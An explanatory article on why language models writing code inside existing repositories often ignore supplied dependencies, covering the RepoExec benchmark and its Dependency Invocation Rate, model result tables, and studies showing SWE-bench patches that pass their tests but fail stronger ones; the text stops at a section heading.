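# Repository-level code generation: why language models fail to use the project context they are given

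## What is repository-level code generation, and what counts as ignoring the project?

Repository-level code generation means using a language model to write code that has to work inside an existing software project. A repository is the project's full set of files, including code, tests and documents. In standalone generation, an older and simpler task, a model receives a description, such as "return the largest number in a list", and writes a self-contained function.

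Most programming work takes place in an existing project. A developer who adds a function to a large project can call functions that colleagues have already written. The new function has to raise the errors that the rest of the code expects, and it should not duplicate something the project already does. In *Do Not Treat Code as Natural Language*, Le-Anh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) say that a model's code must likewise match the current state of the repository, respect its existing dependencies and follow the project's conventions. A dependency is a function, class, variable or package that the new code can call or refer to. The dependencies that matter most for this problem are in the same repository.

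Researchers usually study a version of the task in which the model fills in one function, most often in Python. The model receives the function's signature (the line with its name and inputs) and usually a docstring, a natural-language description of what the function does, written inside it. The rest of the input is project context, meaning whatever the project supplies besides the task description, such as neighbouring code, imports, documentation and rules.

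### From the project to the prompt

A whole repository is often too long to put in front of a model, and most of it has no bearing on the function in question. Something has to choose. Le-Anh and colleagues write the process as a formula:

$$C = G(P \oplus R(P, K))$$

Here $K$ is the repository, and $P$ is the prompt, which consists of the signature and the docstring. $R$ is retrieval, the step that selects parts of the repository to show the model. The operator $\oplus$ joins the selected parts to the prompt, $G$ is the model, and $C$ is the code it generates. The formula separates two kinds of failure, one where $R$ selects the wrong code and one where $G$ makes poor use of the right code.

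Many retrieval methods come from text search and rank pieces of code by how much they resemble the prompt. Some count shared words and give rare words more weight. Others turn the prompt and each piece of code into lists of numbers and compare the lists. Le-Anh and colleagues point out that resemblance is unreliable here, because a helper function can be essential to the new code but share almost no words with the description of that code.

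The model $G$ may be a base model, trained only to continue text, or an instruction-tuned model, trained further to carry out requests. With a base model, the experimenter provides the imports, the dependencies and the unfinished function, and the model continues the text. An instruction-tuned model can also receive a request in plain words, such as to complete the function using the code above it.

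Coding agents select much of the project context themselves. A coding agent is a model that works in a loop, reading files, running commands and editing code until it submits a result. The software that gives the model these tools is called the harness. Many projects now also keep an instruction file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, where developers write their rules for coding agents.

Researchers mostly score the generated code by running tests. A test calls the new function on a chosen input and compares its output with the expected output. The expected output normally agrees with the reference solution, which is the code that the project's developers or the benchmark's creators wrote for the same task. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method. The usual score is pass@1, the share of tasks on which a model's single attempt passes all the tests. Good tests include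 edge cases, which are unusual or extreme inputs, such as an empty string or a number where the function expects text. The problems in the next example occur on edge cases.

### One function, written twice

*REPOEXEC* (Le Hai, Nguyen and Bui, 2024) illustrates its benchmark, RepoExec, with the function `camel_case_to_snake`, which converts names from camel case to snake case. Camel case joins the words of a name and capitalizes each new one, as in `MyFileName`, while snake case puts them in lowercase, separated by underscores, as in `my_file_name`.

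The function belongs to a small Python library for checking and changing strings (pieces of text in a program). According to Python String Utils' *Overview*, the library keeps its checks in `validation.py`, its conversions in `manipulation.py`, its own errors in `errors.py` and its search patterns in `_regex.py`. So three other files are worth checking when writing a new conversion.

The docstring, which also appears in Python String Utils' *String Manipulation*, has these parts:

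- The job: "Convert a camel case string into a snake case one."
- A condition, in parentheses: "The original string is returned if is not a valid camel case string."
- An example: `'ThisIsACamelStringTest'` becomes `'this_is_a_camel_case_string_test'`.
- The inputs and output: `input_string`, of type `str`, is the text to convert, `separator` is the sign to put between words, and the function returns the converted string.

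The condition depends on what a "valid" camel case string is, and the docstring has no definition. Nor does it cover input that is not a string at all. The answers to both are in the four dependencies that the prompt places ahead of the function:

| Dependency | What it supplies |
|---|---|
| `is_string` | A check that returns true if an object is a string |
| `is_camel_case` | A check that returns true if a string fits the project's definition of camel case |
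| `InvalidInputError` | The project's own error for input that is not a string |
| `CAMEL_CASE_REPLACE_RE` | A search pattern that finds the places where a new word begins |

In Python String Utils' *String Validation*, `is_camel_case` is defined so that a string counts as camel case if it consists only of letters and, optionally, digits, contains both uppercase and lowercase letters, and does not start with a digit.

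Suppose a model writes the function from the docstring and what it learned in training. Recipes for this conversion are easy to find. Shuup, an e-commerce project, has one in its code and credits it to a Stack Overflow answer. The version below adapts that recipe so that the caller can choose the separator. It also implements the docstring's condition, based on a reasonable guess that camel case means a mix of uppercase and lowercase letters.

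```python
import re

def camel_case_to_snake(input_string, separator='_'):
    # A guess: camel case mixes capitals and small letters
    has_capital = re.search('[A-Z]', input_string)
    has_small = re.search('[a-z]', input_string)
    if not (has_capital and has_small):
        return input_string
    joined = r'\1' + separator + r'\2'
    step = re.sub('(.)([A-Z][a-z]+)', joined, input_string)
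    return re.sub('([a-z0-9])([A-Z])', joined, step).lower()
```

The other answer uses the dependencies. It is the reference solution, with comments added:

```python
def camel_case_to_snake(input_string, separator='_'):
    if not is_string(input_string):            # the project's check
        raise InvalidInputError(input_string)  # the project's error
    if not is_camel_case(input_string):        # the project's definition
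        return input_string
    return CAMEL_CASE_REPLACE_RE.sub(          # the project's pattern
        lambda m: m.group(1) + separator, input_string
    ).lower()
```

(In their diagram of this example, Le Hai and colleagues also show the default separator as a variable from the project. The library's documentation has the underscore directly in the signature, as here, and nothing in the comparison turns on it.)

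The two functions agree on the first of three inputs and part ways on the others:

| Input | Written from the docstring | Written with the dependencies |
|---|---|---|
| `"ThisIsACamelStringTest"` | `'this_is_a_camel_string_test'` | `'this_is_a_camel_string_test'` |
| `"Hello World"` | `'hello _world'` | `'Hello World'` |
| `5` | a plain `TypeError` | `InvalidInputError` |

The two produce the same output on the ordinary input. Both differ from the docstring's example output, which includes the word "case" even though the input doesn't contain it and the library's own code doesn't produce it. The task description is therefore slightly wrong, and only the project's code shows what the function really does.

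"Hello World" contains a space, so it is not camel case by the project's definition, and the reference solution returns it unchanged. The home-made check accepts it, and the recipe then puts an underscore before the capital W and leaves the space where it was. A careful programmer would probably have excluded spaces, but would then have to guess about underscores, a leading digit, and a single capitalised word such as "Hello", which does count as camel case in this library and comes out as `'hello'`. Someone might guess right on all of these, but a call to `is_camel_case` handles them correctly without the caller having to know the rule.

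Given the number 5, both functions stop with different errors. The home-made version fails by accident when Python's search function receives a number instead of text, which raises Python's general-purpose `TypeError`. The reference solution deliberately raises `InvalidInputError`, with a message that the function expected "str" and received "int". Python String Utils' *Errors* lists this error as a special kind of `TypeError`, so code that catches every `TypeError` will catch both. If the code catches only `InvalidInputError`, it will miss the plain `TypeError`, and the program may crash where its developers thought they had dealt with the problem.

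The search pattern `CAMEL_CASE_REPLACE_RE` puts a separator only where a letter comes directly before a capital. The reference solution therefore turns the valid camel case name `Area51Map` into `'area51map'`, because the character before the M is a digit, while the home-made version returns `'area51_map'`. The second result is wrong for this project, even though many readers will prefer it, because any file name or database field that the existing code has already produced will have the first form.

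Such mistakes leave the project with two definitions of camel case that someone must keep consistent, and a reviewer has to spend time spotting the difference. They also matter more broadly because the task is a small, checkable case of whether a model does what a person meant. The developer who asked for this function wanted it to follow the project's definition of camel case and supplied that definition, but didn't explicitly say to use it.

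### What counts as ignoring the project

A model has ignored the project when the project supplied something relevant to the task and the model's code takes no account of it. The term describes the code, not the model's state of mind. Some cases are milder than others. If a model wrote Python's built-in test `isinstance(input_string, str)` in place of `is_string`, nothing would change today, because the body of `is_string` is exactly that test. The copy would matter only if the developers later changed what they accept as a string. But replacing `is_camel_case` with a guess changes the function's behaviour at once.

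A function that disregards the project can also come about in quite different ways, and they call for different remedies.

The relevant code may never have reached the model. If retrieval missed `validation.py`, or an agent never opened it, the model had to invent its own check. `InvalidInputError` would be easy to miss because the description of a case conversion has almost nothing in common with it. The fault here is in $R$, and even a better $G$ could succeed only through a lucky guess or memory of this library from training.

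The model can also fail to use code that is in its prompt. Here, the prompt contained the full definition of `is_camel_case`, but the model still wrote its own check. Better search cannot help in this case because the search had already found the function.

A model can also use a dependency incorrectly. Suppose it calls all four dependencies in `camel_case_to_snake` but tests for camel case before it tests for a string. If the input is the number 5, which is not camel case, the function returns 5 and never reaches the line that raises the error. Or suppose the model writes `raise InvalidInputError("input must be a string")`, passing a message as it would for most Python errors. This class expects the offending object and builds the message from the object's type. Because it receives a string instead, the user reads that the function expected "str" and received "str". Both versions contain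 every dependency, so a check that only counts names would miss these errors.

Breaking a stated rule is different from not using a helper function, because the rule is an instruction and the helper is merely available. For example, Python String Utils is advertised as having no external dependencies, meaning packages from outside the project. If the developers made this a rule in an instruction file, and an agent read the file but still imported an outside package to do the conversion, the agent would have broken the rule even if the function returned the right string for every input.

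These failures can be hard to tell apart from the finished code alone. The home-made check in the first version of `camel_case_to_snake` would look the same whether `is_camel_case` was missing from the prompt or appeared ten lines above the cursor. Distinguishing the two cases requires the prompt or, with an agent, the log of the files it opened. An experimenter can also rule out retrieval as the cause by putting every dependency of the reference solution into the prompt and seeing whether the model still writes its own check.

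## How is use of supplied dependencies measured, and what did the first measurements find?

To run that experiment, a researcher needs a way to score which dependencies an answer uses, and most early benchmarks had none. Some, such as CrossCodeEval and CoCoMIC, compared the text of the generated code with the text of the reference solution. This is easier than running the project, and across many answers it tracks correctness quite well. *On the Impacts of Contexts on Repository-Level Code Generation* (Hai, Nguyen and Bui, 2024) found a correlation of 0.92 between pass@1 and CodeBLEU, a similarity score designed for code. But the scores of correct and incorrect solutions overlapped considerably, so similarity is a poor guide to whether a single answer is correct. For example, deleting one colon from a Python function hardly changes its text but stops it from running.

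Other benchmarks evaluated generated code by running tests. Two of the best known, HumanEval and MBPP, consist mostly of standalone functions, which have no project context for a model to use. DevEval takes its functions from real repositories and runs the projects' existing tests. Its pass rates show whether the code works, but not whether it uses the project's own functions, because an answer that copies the body of `is_string` passes just as one that calls it does.

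### Counting dependencies the model never saw

Wang, Zhang and colleagues counted dependencies directly in *Teaching Code LLMs to Use Autocompletion Tools in Repository-Level Code Generation* (January 2024). They built ToolGen, which lets a model use an autocompletion tool as it writes code. Such tools, found in code editors, analyse the project and list the names that can come next. In the paper's opening example, the model CodeLlama follows `self.` with `_updates`, an attribute that the object doesn't have. The tool lists 68 attributes that do exist, including the right one, `_registered_updates`.

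Wang and colleagues called their measure Dependency Coverage:

$$\text{DepCov} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} |EXP(pred_i) \cap DEP(gt_i)|}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} |DEP(gt_i)|}$$

$DEP(gt_i)$ is the set of expressions in the $i$-th reference solution that refer to the project's own functions and attributes, and $EXP(pred_i)$ is the set of all expressions in the model's answer. The sums run over all $N$ functions before the division, so a function with ten dependencies counts ten times as much as a function with one.

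The test set had 12,406 Python functions from 671 repositories. After ordinary fine-tuning (further training on example functions), CodeGPT covered 8.7% of the dependencies, CodeT5 11.0% and the 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama 14.0%. Adding the autocompletion tool raised these figures to 12.1%, 15.0% and 18.4%. Wang and colleagues describe this as an improvement of 31% to 39%, which is the relative gain; the absolute gain was about four percentage points. The tool did far more to stop models from inventing names than to help them choose the names the developers used. The share of CodeLlama's functions free of syntax errors, undefined variables and non-existent attributes rose from 49.7% to 72.0%.

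The models received only a signature and a docstring, and a model that has never seen `_registered_updates` can only guess at it. These results are therefore not evidence that models ignore the project context they are given.

### RepoExec supplies the parts of the answer

In RepoExec, the source of the camel-case example, the model does see the dependencies. Hai, Nguyen and Bui posted their paper in June 2024, and a later version added models from 2025.

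The benchmark has 355 Python functions from open-source repositories that earlier studies of automatic test generation had used, which made the projects easier to install and run. Hai and colleagues kept functions that had thorough docstrings and produced outputs a test could check. They found each function's dependencies by static analysis, which inspects code without running it. The analysis collects the names the reference solution uses, drops the function's own parameters and type labels, and traces each remaining name to its definition in the repository. The prompt contains those definitions and ends with the unfinished function. Each problem has about 99 tests on average, including edge cases that a language model wrote to catch weak answers.

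This setup is easier than real development. A developer in a large project has to pick the right helper out of hundreds, but here the prompt defines only what the reference solution uses. The only unneeded names in the camel-case prompt are a few in the import lines, such as `is_snake_case` and `is_integer`, which come without definitions. The prompts are also short, averaging 363 tokens (the names, symbols and other small units of code) in their longest form. Only 22.8% of the problems involve a dependency from another file, so the camel-case function, which has three, is harder in this respect than most. If a model leaves out a dependency in a RepoExec problem, the cause can't be a failed search or a long prompt.

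Hai and colleagues also varied how much of each dependency the model saw:

| Context size | What the prompt contains for each function or class | Average prompt length |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Signature, docstring and body | 363 tokens |
| Medium | Signature and docstring | 253 tokens |
| Small | Signature only | 180 tokens |

In the small version, `is_camel_case` shrinks to a single line that gives its name, its input and its true-or-false return type. That line omits the project's rules for camel case, but a model can still write the target function correctly by calling `is_camel_case`. Variables such as `CAMEL_CASE_REPLACE_RE` appear in full in all three versions.

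### The Dependency Invocation Rate

To score the answers, Hai and colleagues introduced the Dependency Invocation Rate, or DIR:

$$\text{DIR} = \frac{|D_g \cap D_s|}{|D_s|}$$

$D_s$ is the set of supplied dependencies, which the static analysis took from the reference solution, and $D_g$ is the set of identifiers in the generated code. DIR is the share of supplied dependencies whose names appear in the generated code.

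For `camel_case_to_snake`, $D_s$ has four members: `is_string`, `is_camel_case`, `InvalidInputError` and `CAMEL_CASE_REPLACE_RE`. The answers from the earlier example, along with two variants of the reference solution, score as follows:

| Answer | Supplied names it contains | DIR | Behaves like the reference solution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the docstring | 0 of 4 | 0% | No |
| Reference solution | 4 of 4 | 100% | Yes |
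| Reference solution with `isinstance` in place of `is_string` | 3 of 4 | 75% | Yes |
| All four dependencies, but with the camel-case check before the string check | 4 of 4 | 100% | No |

DIR separates the first two answers, as Hai and colleagues intended. But it ranks the last two in the wrong order if the goal is code that works today. The last answer mishandles the number 5 and still scores 100%, because DIR only counts whether the names appear, not whether they are used correctly. A program could also score 100% by mentioning all four names in lines that do nothing.

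DIR also treats the reference solution as the only right way to write the function. The helper `is_camel_case` uses another of the project's search patterns, `CAMEL_CASE_TEST_RE`. If a model's code matched the input against that pattern directly, it would apply the project's own definition of camel case but get no credit for `is_camel_case`. Every dependency has the same weight, so replacing `is_string` (harmless for now) lowers the score as much as replacing `is_camel_case` with a guess. The denominator contains only the dependencies that the reference solution uses, so unnecessary calls don't lower the score.

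Finally, $D_s$ includes only direct dependencies. The body of `is_camel_case` refers to `CAMEL_CASE_TEST_RE` and to another helper, `is_full_string`, but neither definition is in the prompt. Hai and colleagues acknowledge this limit and explain that including deeper chains would make the prompts much longer. In a real project, however, programmers often have to read the code a helper depends on before they can use it safely, and RepoExec provides little evidence about whether models do this.

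Despite those reservations, DIR is useful alongside pass@1. A low DIR on a problem where the model was given every definition is a good reason to inspect the code.

### Results for 18 models

The models in RepoExec's main table are now old, so their scores are mostly of historical interest. The table below gives the results with full context. With the plain prompt, the model continues the supplied code, and the instruction prompt adds a natural-language request. Hai and colleagues tried the instruction prompt on nine of the instruction-tuned models.

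| Model | Group in the paper | Plain: pass@1 | Plain: DIR | Instruction: pass@1 | Instruction: DIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13b-Python | base | 38.65 | 62.26 | – | – |
| StarCoder | base | 28.08 | 58.75 | – | – |
| StarCoder2-15b | base | 27.77 | 60.57 | – | – |
| Mixtral-8x7B | base | 22.82 | 55.90 | – | – |
| Phi-2 | base | 19.04 | 48.22 | – | – |
| Phi-1 | base | 14.99 | 43.17 | – | – |
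| DeepSeek-R1 | instruction-tuned | 42.57 | 70.86 | 39.71 | 53.78 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | instruction-tuned | 42.00 | 80.35 | 41.71 | 62.58 |
| CodeLlama-34b-Python | instruction-tuned | 40.93 | 68.85 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | instruction-tuned | 37.14 | 81.43 | 38.00 | 68.15 |
| Llama 3.1-405B-Instruct | instruction-tuned | 34.86 | 78.81 | 39.43 | 73.26 |
| WizardCoder-Python-13B | instruction-tuned | 34.31 | 62.90 | 26.20 | 67.32 |
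| GPT-4o-mini | instruction-tuned | 30.29 | 74.75 | 32.29 | 53.34 |
| Phind-CodeLlama-34B-v2 | instruction-tuned | 30.08 | 59.47 | – | – |
| CodeLlama-13b-Instruct | instruction-tuned | 28.56 | 57.09 | 25.66 | 62.04 |
| GPT-3.5 | instruction-tuned | 27.27 | 63.59 | 23.82 | 40.55 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7b-Instruct | instruction-tuned | 25.18 | 58.50 | – | – |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | instruction-tuned | 23.41 | 59.83 | 18.11 | 67.73 |

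GPT-4o had the highest DIR, 81.43%, which means it left nearly a fifth of the dependencies supplied in the prompt unused. Most of the smaller models left about two fifths unused. Every model solved fewer than half of the problems.

CodeLlama-13b-Python is a base model and much smaller than GPT-4o. It solved about as many problems (38.65% against GPT-4o's 37.14%, a gap of roughly five problems, which is too small to rank them), but its DIR was 19 points lower. Pass@1 alone would not show this difference. The two measures also diverged for DeepSeek-R1, which passed the most tests but had a DIR well below the highest.

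Hai and colleagues report a strong correlation between pass@1 and DIR, and conclude that better use of context leads to more correct code. Across the 18 models in the table, the correlation under the plain prompt is about 0.8. But stronger models could be better at both, so the correlation doesn't show that one causes the other. The paper's appendix lists a second set of 18 models, some of which are also in the table, each with the prompt that suited it best. The correlation there is only about 0.3. The reasoning model QwQ scored higher than the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on pass@1 (37.43 against 28.00) but lower on DIR (57.07 against 71.68).

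### Why medium context did worse than small

Hai and colleagues ran 13 of the models on all three context sizes with the plain prompt. Full context gave every model its best pass@1. Medium context contains more information than small context, but it gave a lower DIR for all 13 models and a lower pass@1 for all but GPT-3.5.

| Model (plain prompt) | Full: pass@1 / DIR | Medium: pass@1 / DIR | Small: pass@1 / DIR |
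|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13b-Python | 38.65 / 62.26 | 32.96 / 56.38 | 35.66 / 62.67 |
| StarCoder2-15b | 27.77 / 60.57 | 18.70 / 39.28 | 23.27 / 53.49 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 22.82 / 55.90 | 19.38 / 47.22 | 20.54 / 53.40 |
| GPT-3.5 | 27.27 / 63.59 | 23.15 / 52.79 | 22.59 / 55.22 |

Adding docstrings to the signatures made the models perform worse. Hai and colleagues suspect that the models took the dependencies for examples to imitate. In the medium version of the camel-case prompt, the helpers `is_string` and `is_camel_case` each have a signature, a docstring and no body. The target function, `camel_case_to_snake`, follows in the same form, so a model that continues the pattern leaves it empty too. In the small version, the helpers have no docstrings, so the target function looks different from them.

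The outputs fit this guess. Hai and colleagues found many empty functions with medium context, and these made up over 31% of StarCoder2's outputs. An empty function passes almost no tests and uses no dependencies. If the empty functions were spread evenly over the problems, StarCoder2's other outputs would have had a pass@1 of about 27 and a DIR of about 57, close to its scores with full context. On this rough estimate, the empty functions explain nearly the whole drop.

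The instruction prompt provides another check because it states explicitly that there is a function to write. Four models were tested with both prompts at all three context sizes. With the plain prompt, their DIR was 2 to 6 points lower with medium context than with small context. With the instruction prompt, two models had a slightly higher DIR with medium context and two had a slightly lower one. The drop disappeared when the prompt no longer looked like a row of unfinished functions, which is good evidence that the layout caused it rather than the docstrings' content.

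With function signatures alone, CodeLlama-13b-Python used about as many dependencies as it did with full context (62.67 against 62.26), but its solve rate was three percentage points lower. This suggests that a name is often enough to make a model call a function, while seeing the body helps the model call it correctly. Hai and colleagues point out that names carry much of a function's meaning, and that a shorter prompt leaves the model little else to use.

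### Rewording the task as a request

Hai and colleagues wrote two versions of the instruction prompt. The first begins with the request to write the function, and the imports, dependencies and unfinished function follow as the start of the model's reply. The second begins with the dependencies, followed by the request, with a note that the code above "includes necessary dependencies" for the function. The paper reports one combined score per model, so the effects of the two versions can't be separated.

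Switching from the plain prompt to the instruction prompt changed DIR by up to 23 points, even though the project stayed the same. DIR fell from 81.43 to 68.15 for GPT-4o, from 80.35 to 62.58 for DeepSeek-V3, and from 63.59 to 40.55 for GPT-3.5. It also fell for DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1. But it rose from 59.83 to 67.73 for Mixtral-Instruct, and by about 5 points each for WizardCoder and CodeLlama-13b-Instruct.

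Pass@1 moved in the opposite direction from DIR for six of the nine models. Under the instruction prompt, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 used fewer of the dependencies but solved more of the problems, while the three models whose DIR rose solved fewer. Both scores fell for the other three. These results do not fit well with the idea that using more dependencies leads to more correct code. They also show that a DIR score depends on both the model and the prompt. GPT-4o-mini scores far higher than Mixtral-Instruct with the plain prompt but far lower with the instruction prompt.

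### Do base models pass more tests, and instruction-tuned models use more dependencies?

The paper's best-known conclusion is that base models are better at producing code that passes the tests, while instruction-tuned models make better use of the dependencies. Hai and colleagues support the claim about dependencies by comparing models of the same size. WizardCoder's DIR is about 5 points higher than CodeLlama-13b-Python's, and Mixtral-Instruct's is more than 10 points higher than plain Mixtral's.

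Both comparisons set an instruction-tuned model with the instruction prompt against a base model with the plain prompt. The model and the prompt change together. Holding the plain prompt fixed gives a more mixed picture:

- Mixtral-Instruct still has a higher DIR than Mixtral, 59.83 against 55.90. But it also passes marginally more tests, so the first half of the claim fails for this pair.
- WizardCoder, which its developers made by tuning CodeLlama-13b-Python, passes fewer tests than that model. Its DIR is practically the same, 62.90 against 62.26.
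- CodeLlama-13b-Instruct passes ten percentage points fewer than CodeLlama-13b-Python and has a lower DIR as well, 57.09. Even with the instruction prompt it only draws level, at 62.04.

The CodeLlama pair doesn't isolate the effect of instruction tuning, because the Python version had extra training on Python code that the Instruct version did not. The paper also lists CodeLlama-34b-Python among the instruction-tuned models, but the smaller CodeLlama-13b-Python among the base models. If the 34b model is also a base model, it is the strongest in that group, and it has a much higher DIR than Phind-CodeLlama-34B-v2, an instruction-tuned model of the same family and size.

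The first half of the claim holds up reasonably well among the smaller models, but the second half does not hold as a general rule. The highest DIRs in the table belong to instruction-tuned models, but GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 are also far larger than any of the base models, and the paper has no base versions of them for comparison. No base model received the instruction prompt either, so Mixtral-Instruct's biggest gain may have come from the prompt's wording rather than the tuning. Better support comes from a separate experiment in which Hai and colleagues trained four models on examples rich in dependencies and raised the DIR of all four. Ordinary instruction tuning, which isn't aimed at dependencies, may well not have the same effect.

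### Newer models

Researchers have continued to use RepoExec, but mostly to compare retrieval methods. The model then gets only the dependencies the method finds, so a low DIR can mean that the prompt lacked the right code. These scores can't be compared directly with those of 2024 and 2025.

The most recent DIR scores are from *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (Le-Anh, Hai and colleagues, September 2026), which tested three models with several retrieval methods. These included Hydra, from Le-Anh and colleagues' earlier paper *Do Not Treat Code as Natural Language*, and the paper's new method, CrossCoder, which also searches the source code of outside packages.

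| Model | No project context: pass@1 / DIR | Hydra: pass@1 / DIR | CrossCoder: pass@1 / DIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 19.49 / 22.86 | 39.94 / 60.26 | 43.55 / 68.25 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.51 / 21.46 | 43.27 / 51.29 | 46.48 / 60.14 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 28.62 / 28.85 | 50.18 / 70.03 | 50.62 / 74.39 |

Models given no project context still name between a fifth and three tenths of the dependencies, so a DIR of 60 is less impressive than it looks. Some names are probably easy to guess or appear in the docstring, and a model may remember others from training, since the repositories are public.

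The larger of the two closely related GPT-OSS models passed more tests than the smaller one under all six methods in the study, but its DIR was lower each time, by 9 points with Hydra. DIR doesn't distinguish between rewriting helpers that the model should have called and finding good solutions that differ from the developers'. Still, the result is evidence against the assumption that models automatically make better use of a project's code as they get better at passing tests.

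Small models still score much lower. In *Do Not Treat Code as Natural Language*, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder had a DIR between 46 and 53, depending on the retrieval method, and the 1.5-billion-parameter version had a DIR between 40 and 45.

For coding agents, there are newer pass rates but no DIR figures. Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Rivet*, ran agents on RepoExec in October 2026 without giving them the reference solution's dependencies. GPT-5 with a standard harness solved 47.32% of the problems, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 44.23%. With Rivet, a method for choosing which project code to show the agent, the cheaper GPT-5-mini solved 53.52%, and Qwen3.5-397B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and MiMo-V2.5 each solved between 50% and 53%. Stronger models existed by then, so these figures probably understate what the best agents could do. Pan and colleagues scored only whether the code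 passed, so their results don't show how often passing solutions called the project's own functions and how often the agents wrote new ones.

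## Why can code pass its tests and still miss what the developer wanted?

A task description rarely contains every requirement. In the `camel_case_to_snake` example, the project's code settled several cases that the docstring left open. A reviewer would also expect things like a style that matches the rest of the library. If no test checks these points, the generated code can miss all of them and still pass.

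Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, call an answer "plausible" when it passes a given set of tests. A plausible answer may still be incorrect, because correctness depends on what the software should do with every input it may receive, and the tests cover only some of those inputs.

An agent that checks its code with generated tests can still miss what the developer wanted, because the tests can repeat the misreading that produced the code. Wu and colleagues, who audited 33 studies, describe an experiment in which models wrote patches, or sets of edits to a project's code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 229 patches that passed machine-written tests, but 50 of them failed the benchmark's hidden tests. For GPT-4o, 58 of 176 failed. When the models revised their code against the machine-written tests, more patches passed those tests, but the share of passing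 patches that failed the hidden tests rose from 21.8% to 25.5% for Claude and from 33.0% to 35.9% for GPT-4o.

### What extra edge-case tests caught in RepoExec

RepoExec includes a small experiment on how much the choice of tests matters. Hai and colleagues built its tests in two rounds. In the first, the model CodeLlama-13b received the existing function, body included, and wrote assertions, which are statements that a certain call returns a certain value. The researchers took the first 20 and removed any that Python couldn't parse or that never called the function. (The line `assert 1` always passes and tests nothing.)

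They then ran the remaining tests on the existing function and dropped those that crashed. If a test expected a different value from the one the function returned, a program replaced the expected value with the returned one. They also ran each test ten times to catch results that varied at random.

In the second round, GPT-3.5 received the function and the first tests, and wrote more tests. One of its three prompts was a request for corner cases that the first tests had missed. The new tests went through the same filters.

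Line coverage, the share of the existing function's lines that the tests run, rose from 92.46% to 96.25%, while pass@1 fell by more than five points. Only the tests had changed, so the first round of tests had accepted answers that behaved differently from the project's code.

Line coverage is a weak guide to how much a set of tests can catch. The reference solution for `camel_case_to_snake` has five statements in its body. The input `"ThisIsACamelStringTest"` runs three of them, `"Hello World"` adds a fourth, and the number 5 adds the last, so the three tests together reach full coverage. But an answer that uses the project's two checks and its error, then converts the name with the Stack Overflow recipe, would pass all three tests and still get `Area51Map` wrong.

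Hai and colleagues then examined several solutions. They report that most did not fully use the supplied context and mainly addressed the problem as described in natural language, overlooking the edge cases the developer had in mind. In an example from their appendix that fits this account, an instruction-tuned model used the supplied dependencies to raise an error on an edge case that a base model missed.

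The observation is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The paper doesn't say how many solutions "several" and "most" refer to, or how the researchers chose them. It also doesn't compare them with solutions that passed the stronger tests. Those may have left out just as many dependencies, in which case underused context would not explain the failures. The researchers could easily have checked this by comparing the DIR of passing and failing solutions to the same problem.

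Another difficulty is that the tests' expected values come from the existing code. If CodeLlama had copied the mistaken example from the `camel_case_to_snake` docstring into a test, the replacement step would have put in the correct value. But if the existing code had a bug, the same step would put the wrong value into the test. A model that followed an accurate docstring and avoided the bug would then fail, so some of the five-point drop may come from reasonable answers.

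### Accepted patches that fail stronger tests

Most evidence from real maintenance work comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark of issues (bug reports and requests) from projects on GitHub. The agent receives an issue and the repository as it stood before the fix, and submits a patch. The patch counts as a solution if it passes hidden tests taken from the original pull request, the proposed change in which a developer fixed the issue. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that software engineers screened for fairness.

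In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) rechecked 877 accepted patches from three agents. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. When the researchers ran all the project's tests, 68 of the patches (7.8%) failed. One of these was for Django, a framework for building websites. The patch was supposed to encode session data in an older format under a certain setting, but its encoder didn't match `_legacy_decode`, the project's existing function for decoding that format. The agent's repository contained both the decoder and a test that would have exposed the mismatch.

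The researchers next had a language model write tests that pass with the agent's patch and fail with the reference patch, or the reverse. They found such tests for 260 of the 877 patches, or 29.6%. A difference in behaviour is not necessarily an error, so they read 77 of these patches closely. They judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and could not decide on the other 51.

Half of the 22 incorrect patches resolved the reported issue but broke something else. In SymPy, a mathematics library, a point with ordinary coordinates triggered an error about imaginary coordinates whenever automatic evaluation was off. The agent's patch skipped the check in that mode, which removed the error but also let the library accept the imaginary coordinates that the check was meant to reject.

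Wang, Pradel and Liu estimate from this sample that 11% of the accepted patches are incorrect. Wu and colleagues point out that the estimate holds only if the sample is representative.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote new tests for all 500 tasks. A language model first wrote tests for lines that the reference patch affects but earlier tests had not run. A model then produced deliberately faulty versions of the reference patch that still passed the original tests. Three models voted on whether each version was really faulty, and further tests targeted the faults that had been missed.

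The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 accepted patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents at the end of 2025, and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. Scores fell by an average of 16.5 points on a sample of 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark in several programming languages, so harder tasks apparently don't come with more thorough tests.

Yu and colleagues also found flaws in the new tests. In 53 tasks, a test required some detail of the reference patch that a correct solution need not share. The researchers revised or removed those tests and included the tasks in the figure of 2,184. Without these tasks, the count is 1,683, or 15.2%. This number is safer, but it still depends on the researchers having caught every unfair test.

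They also classified the errors in 100 of the rejected patches. Incomplete fixes, which handle the main case but miss an edge condition, made up 35%, and wrong types and boundary errors made up 13%. The largest group, at 47%, had faulty logic. Those errors may have little to do with unstated requirements, because an agent can understand exactly what the developer wants and still write a bug.

*ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, tests whether agents can build 480 projects from short, vague requests. The agents could ask a simulated user up to 16 questions. The researchers scored the results separately on cases from the original projects' tests and on cases they had added for boundary values, special constraints and stress. All six models did worse on the added cases. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 41.4% of the original cases and 35.5% of the added ones, and GPT-5.5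 passed 42.0% and 32.8%.

The agents started from an empty project, so these scores don't measure whether models ignore existing code. The added cases may also simply be harder. But the gap between ordinary and edge-case behaviour persisted in models from 2026.

### What maintainers reject

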